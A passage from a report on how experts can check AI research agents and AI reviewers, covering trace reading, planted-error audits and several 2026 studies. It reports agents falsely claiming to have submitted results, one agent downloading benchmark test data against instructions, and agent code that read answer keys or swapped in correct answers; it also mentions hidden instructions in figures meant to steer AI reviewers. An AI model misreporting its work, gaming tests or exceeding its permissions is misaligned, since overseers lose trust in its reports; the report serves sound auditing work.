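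*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) argues that no single trace can show whether an answer came from the data, because two agents could produce identical traces on one dataset and then respond differently if the data changed. Finding out requires changing the data. For 18 questions about gene activity in single cells, Zhang and Li either removed the evidence for the correct answer or edited the data to support a different answer.

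Claude agents answered 95% of the original questions correctly, and 83% without any data. They answered correctly and also responded properly to both changes in only 41% of runs. In one run, an agent noticed that the gene *PECAM1* was missing from the data and still chose it as "the only option left". The multiple-choice format encouraged this, and a biologist might also reasonably trust established knowledge over one odd dataset. But in most runs that kept the old answer after a reversal, the agent never mentioned a conflict. On ten questions about genes, hiding the gene names raised the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence from 58% to 93%, so the agents could analyse the data but often let what they already knew override it.

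The hospital could run a similar test by reversing the order of the marker values, so that the highest becomes the lowest. If the agent still reports that a high marker predicts readmission, its conclusion didn't come from the table.

### What to look for in a trace

An expert can compare an agent's conclusion directly with the tool outputs in its trace, which record the information the agent received, provided the harness logged them correctly. The expert can do this without settling whether the written reasoning reflects how the agent reached its conclusion.

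An expert should check for contradictory results that the agent passed over. As in the ester example, the expert can find the last test of the final answer, then the agent's reason for discounting it. Searching for words such as "despite" and "discrepancy" near the end of a trace is a good way to start. The agent's reason may be sound, but it should explain the particular mismatch.

The expert should also check for rival explanations that the agent never tested. This means writing down one or two rivals, working out what each predicts, which is the step models did badly, and then looking for a run that could tell them apart. In Gogleva and colleagues' study, agents that had both raised and lowered the activity of the true cause diagnosed it correctly 71% of the time, compared with 4% for those that had changed it in only one direction. However, agents that already suspected the right cause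 may simply have tested it more thoroughly. At the hospital, an obvious rival is that the result depends on how the agent handled data from patients who died, so the trace should contain a run that excludes them.

The third problem to look for is a failed check followed by a confident summary. The expert should compare each statement in the summary with the output it describes. In Weston and colleagues' study, 33 of Opus 5.5's 198 runs at maximum effort ran out of budget and never submitted an answer. In 16 of those 33 runs, the agent still reported that it had submitted its results.

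An analysis can be bad even if its trace has none of these faults. If the hospital agent never reran its model without the patients who died, it would have no contradictory result to ignore, and its trace could look orderly.

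## Tests of reviewers: people, AI reviewers and checks that run the code

Reading a trace this closely takes hours, so an expert can do it for only a few results. A colleague, an AI reviewer or a program that recomputes the numbers has to check the rest. Researchers have begun to test these reviewers by planting errors in a report and counting how many they find.

### Errors caught and false alarms

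A planted-error test has to measure two rates. The catch rate is the share of planted errors that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound claims that the reviewer flags as well. The catch rate means little alone, because a reviewer who flags every claim catches every error. If a share $b$ of the claims are wrong, the catch rate is $c$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, then the share of flagged claims that are truly wrong is

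$$\frac{bc}{bc+(1-b)f}.$$

Tests of AI reviewers often plant far more errors than a real report is likely to contain, which makes the reviewer's flags look more trustworthy than they will be in use. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of the errors in a report of 100 claims and also flags 10% of the sound claims. If 50 claims are wrong, it flags on average 40 of them and five sound ones, so 89% of its flags are right. If five are wrong, it flags four of them and 9.5 sound ones, so only about 30% of its flags are right.

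### Corrupted claims and the records behind them

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (*DiscoveryAgent*, 2026) built a research agent that saves a checkpoint after every action so that an auditor agent can look up the evidence behind each claim. To test such auditors, they used the final reports of DiscoveryAgent, Kosmos and an ordinary coding agent run in a loop, each of which had built a classifier for variable stars. They took 50 claims from each report and corrupted 25, repeating this with five different selections. The corruptions included changing a number, inflating an effect, removing a stated limitation and describing a validation that never took place.

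The auditor ran on one of three GPT-5.6 models and labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. Only "misrepresented" counted as a catch. Queen and colleagues scored the results with F1, which combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are right and equals 1 for a perfect auditor. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, the auditor scored 0.965 on DiscoveryAgent's records, and the two smaller models did nearly as well. Scores were lower on the records of Kosmos and the coding agent, with larger drops for the two smaller models.

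When the auditor had DiscoveryAgent's report but none of its records, the score fell to 0.268. An auditor that flagged all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so this one must have left most of the corrupted claims unflagged. That is reasonable without evidence, but it means that a lack of objections from a reviewer who saw only the report is weak evidence that the report is correct.

Even a score of 0.965 would be less impressive on a real report. If a reviewer caught 96.5% of the errors in the test and 96.5% of its flags were correct, its false-alarm rate would be 3.5%. At those rates, only about 36% of its flags would be correct in a report where 2% of the claims are wrong.

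The Kosmos report originally stated that 44.3% of the stars had data in one colour band. Six audits used a version that gave a false figure of 58.7% instead. GPT-5.6 Sol missed the error in three of them because the summary it found did not give the true value, only a pointer to another file that did.

The coding agent's report originally warned that the agent used the same validation data to choose its model and to measure final performance, which tends to inflate the score. This warning was removed for three of the audits, and all three missed the omission. The evidence was still in the trace, but scattered across separate experiments. A reviewer can catch a wrong number because it conflicts with a line in a log, but to notice this omission, they have to know that reusing validation data is a problem and look for it. For someone deciding whether to rely on the classifier, the omission probably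 mattered more than a wrong figure for coverage.

Queen and colleagues also gave eight machine-learning researchers up to an hour each to find errors in an AI-written paper. The team had planted 36 errors in it, after discarding the obvious ones. Four of the researchers had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent. Those with the audit agent found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, compared with 0.25 for the others.

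The code-only group was not allowed to use any AI tools, so this fourteenfold difference doesn't show whether an ordinary coding agent would have helped just as much. The people with the audit agent also missed about 90% of the planted errors. Of their 33 findings, 14 matched a planted error, and the other 19 could be false alarms or real faults already in the paper.

An audit agent also traced a serious fault that nobody had planted. It identified the round in which DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data for a protein benchmark, against its instructions. The team restored the checkpoint from the end of the previous round, tightened DiscoveryAgent's access to files and websites, and reran the later work.

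All of this is about whether a report matches its records, so it provides little information about errors that appear in both, such as the hospital agent's handling of patients who died.

### Planted overclaims and natural ones

*Scientist Crew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a system of 30 agents that writes a paper from the code and results of a finished study. Programs recompute the numbers. One auditor agent compares each citation with the cited paper's abstract, and another compares each claim with a ledger of what the data support. Nguyen and Bagci planted five wrong citations and six exaggerated claims in a finished paper, then ran the auditors three times. The auditors flagged every planted error each time and raised two false alarms.

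They did worse on errors that agents had made naturally. Two people checked five finished papers by hand, two from ScientistCrew and three from a single Claude Code agent. They found one wrong number among 618 and one citation that only partly supported its sentence. The most common fault, found in five sentences, was a claim that went beyond what the study had tested. One paper stated that wrong training labels lower the accuracy of "linear classifiers", but the study had tested only one kind, logistic regression.

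ScientistCrew's auditor passed a sentence like this because it had linked the sentence to a correct but narrower claim about logistic regression in the ledger. When it read the finished paper without the ledger, it flagged the sentence. Giving an auditor a list of approved claims can therefore make it less critical.

Nguyen and Bagci then ran the claim auditor on all five papers. It flagged three of the five overreaching sentences, along with 24 of the 173 that people had accepted, so 11% of its flags were right. Of the 151 sentences it didn't flag, two (1.3%) overreached, compared with five of all 178 (2.8%). A pass from this auditor therefore roughly halved the chance that a sentence overreached. A version that first had to list what the study had not tested caught four of the five, with 21 false alarms. Because Nguyen and Bagci designed that version after seeing the five errors, it needs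 a test on new papers.

The same papers show that a check can be useful even when nearly all its flags are wrong. An automatic number checker flagged the one wrong number and 157 of the 528 correct ones. A person who looked up those 158 numbers instead of all 529 would still have found the error. That many false flags are acceptable when each takes a minute to settle, but would be much less so if each required an hour of thought about the study's design.

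On the two studies that both systems wrote up, ScientistCrew, with its extra checks, used about 90 times as many output tokens as the single agent, and both averaged 1.5 errors per paper. Four papers are too few to conclude that the checks made no difference, but the checks didn't remove the overreach.

### 936 agents reviewing one another

In *A Society of AI Scientists*, Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues let 936 agents do research and review one another's work for 12 weeks. The preprint appeared on November 19, 2026, according to issue *No. 036* of a newsletter on AI in science (Torres, 2026). *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the results in detail.

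People in 35 laboratories supplied hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents produced 936 studies, mostly experiments on small open-weight language models, which made it possible to check results by running code. A shared ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. Agents reproduced every headline finding they recomputed from the saved files. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

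In the last week, one laboratory founded a journal with AI referees. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or under four cents each. The referees who read only the text noticed the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. They also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. Only 11 of the 21 drafts that drew the objection were broken, so it would barely help an editor tell broken drafts from corrected ones. The agent that edited the journal wrote that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". A disclosed weakness may still deserve criticism, but an editor has to know whether it was disclosed.

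Reading the code worked much better. When the referees stopped because the journal had run out of credit, the editor opened the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes it had found a mismatch between code and claim in each:

- One program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- One prompt gave the model the functions that it was supposed to discover.
- One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

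A hundred seconds after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. The sample is only three submissions, and Maier doesn't report how often the editor would have wrongly flagged sound code. But each fault is specific enough for someone else to confirm by opening the file.

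A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the submitted data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 (49%) overturned the paper's headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones (20%). The referees' ratings were better than guessing, but an author who answered only the major criticisms would have missed almost a quarter of those that overturned a conclusion. Someone also has to check the scripts, because a badly written one could overturn a sound result.

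The agents were weakest at interpretation. Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof that there was no effect. Suppose a hospital programme lowers readmissions by an estimated 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 2. The result isn't significant, but the programme may still prevent many readmissions. An automated check that recomputed the estimate and interval would confirm both numbers but miss the wrong conclusion that the programme has no effect. In another case, agents plotted thousands of errors caused by limits on their access to a model and described the pattern as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

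### How the agents' papers compared with human ones

Ahmad and colleagues also had two Gemini models rate 202 agent papers and 202 matched human preprints on a 10-point scale, with authorship hidden. The agents' papers scored about two points higher than the human ones for experimental rigour and for keeping claims in line with the evidence, but 0.39 points lower for novelty. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) summarised the project as showing that agents produce rigorous research but still need human guidance.

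The finding on rigour is weaker than that summary suggests. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The raters also read only text, and all 21 text-only judging set-ups the project tested failed a simple check involving text with its words scrambled. High marks for careful claims are also hard to reconcile with the finding that 68% of null-result abstracts contained a misreading of the evidence, although the two figures cover different sets of papers.

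The second comparison used 125 agent studies and 166 human papers on continual learning, or training a model on new tasks without losing its ability on old ones. A fix that beat the strongest baseline appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agent studies. The human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which favour methods that outperform existing ones, while the agent studies had passed no such filter. Most of the agent studies diagnosed a problem without proposing a fix, so 11% is not the success rate of agents that tried to beat a baseline. It does show that the agents rarely produced the kind of result another researcher could use.

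### Judging a method before there are results

Finding a bad design before anyone runs the study saves wasted work. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, tested whether language models can spot bad designs at that stage. They took papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and removed the results, which left 1,099 proposals. They labelled 641 as sound and 458 as weak, based on the soundness scores that the conference's reviewers had given the full papers.

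On average, twelve models approved 74.0% of the weak proposals and 91.8% of the sound ones. Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. Approval rates fell to 19.9% for weak proposals and 36.2% for sound ones. The gap between the two rates fell from 17.8 to 16.3 percentage points, so the average model had become stricter without getting better at telling good designs from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6 did improve, but GPT-5.4, the best model with the standard instructions, rejected every proposal under the strict ones.

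The conference reviewers had seen the results, which could have influenced their scores. Ho and colleagues therefore asked machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals on the plan alone. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound.

The average makes the best model, GPT-5.4, look worse than it is, though. It rejected 73% of the proposals that the experts called unsound and approved 70% of those they called sound. The published percentages imply that the conference reviewers' labels would have scored about 79% and 80% on the same test, so people disagree about soundness too, and GPT-5.4 wasn't far behind them.

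Ho and colleagues also planted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment in 100 sound proposals. GPT-5.4 approved 77% of these proposals before the change and 1% after it. It approved 35% of weak proposals that people had written. As with ScientistCrew, the planted faults were much easier to detect than the natural ones, so a reviewer's score on planted errors is best read as an upper limit on how well it detects natural ones.

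Choosing between two reasonable proposals is harder still. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. People agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of such tests, so the model's result is weak evidence of any skill.

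### AI reviewers against human reviewers

The alternative to an AI reviewer is usually a busy person, and the AI can write the better review. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that journal editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure King and Worthington could construct.

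They also cite two smaller comparisons with opposite results. For 119 articles in BMJ Open, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors compared AI and human reviews of 40 manuscripts without being told which were which, and preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria. A review can be clear, thorough and useful to the author but still miss the error that matters, so ratings of reviews can't replace a test with known errors.

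An AI reviewer's verdict depends heavily on the model and its instructions. Torres (2026), *No. 034*, summarises a test with 357 errors planted in real astrophysics and machine-learning papers, in which the catch rates of three leading models differed by 50 percentage points. The same issue describes an experiment in which one change to the prompt raised acceptance rates more than fourfold on the same papers. Torres (2026), *No. 032*, cites a preprint reporting that AI reviewers' recommendations varied by a factor of six between models. An AI reviewer's approval therefore means very little unless the expert knows which model and prompt were used and how well the reviewer detected known errors.

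Authors can also manipulate an AI reviewer. Torres's later issue mentions published figures containing hidden instructions that could steer such a reviewer towards a favourable verdict. Those instructions wouldn't affect a program that recomputes a number from the data.

### Which checks to hand over

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by about half a standard deviation. But in the experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by about a third of a standard deviation. Results tended to be better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only an association, and the tasks varied widely, but it favours giving each reviewer a separate job over having a person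 reread everything the AI has read.

The evidence on catch rates suggests a division like this:

| Check | Hand over to | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Does each number match the run it came from? | A program that recomputes it | Settling the mismatches |
| Does the code do what the report describes? | An AI auditor with the code and trace | Opening the lines it cites |
| Does each cited paper support its sentence? | An AI auditor with the paper, not just the abstract | Citations that the argument depends on |
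| Would a criticism change the conclusion? | An agent that turns it into a script and runs it | Deciding whether the script is a fair test |
| Does the conclusion go beyond what the study tested? | An AI auditor, for a list of suspect sentences | The verdict on each main claim |
| Are the sample, comparison and controls right for the question? | Nobody outside the field | The whole check |

The check in the second row is worth doing even when the code reruns perfectly. Torres's *No. 034* reports a World Bank audit of 110 published economics and political science articles, of which 85% were computationally reproducible and 26 had substantive coding errors. Even if every irreproducible article was among those 26, about ten articles with errors would still have reproduced. Google's audit of AI-written papers similarly found scores that reran correctly in papers whose stated methods didn't match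 the code.

The last row requires knowledge that may not be in the files. In a study of immune cells, DiscoveryAgent grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, so it treated all genes beginning with "CD" as related. Those letters come from a naming system for molecules on the surface of cells, and an immunologist would know that the genes needn't be related. A later audit found the mistake, which had undermined that round's conclusion. The computational biologist who steered the project compared the work to supervising an early-stage graduate student who is competent at well-defined analyses but needs direction and occasional correction.

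More AI reviewers are a poor substitute for that knowledge. Maier reports that many agents in the 936-agent project shared blind spots because they ran on the same families of models. In *No. 036*, Torres summarises the account of a protein-design competitor who found that a separate reviewer agent helped but shared the other agents' assumptions. Vaccaro and colleagues checked their own pipeline with a model from a different family and found high agreement, but caution that agreement doesn't establish accuracy. Seeing only a summary also makes a reviewer's job harder. For example, people and GPT-5.4 passed reports that reached opposite conclusions about immigration.

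A laboratory can test its own auditor before relying on it. The hospital could take an analysis that a physician and a statistician have already checked, plant ten errors in it, and count how many the auditor catches and how many false alarms it raises. Some errors should change numbers, and others should remove caveats or slightly widen claims, because auditors miss those more often. At least one error should appear consistently in the code, the trace and the report, such as counting patients who died as healthy. If the auditor misses that error, a physician will have to check the choice of patients in every later analysis.
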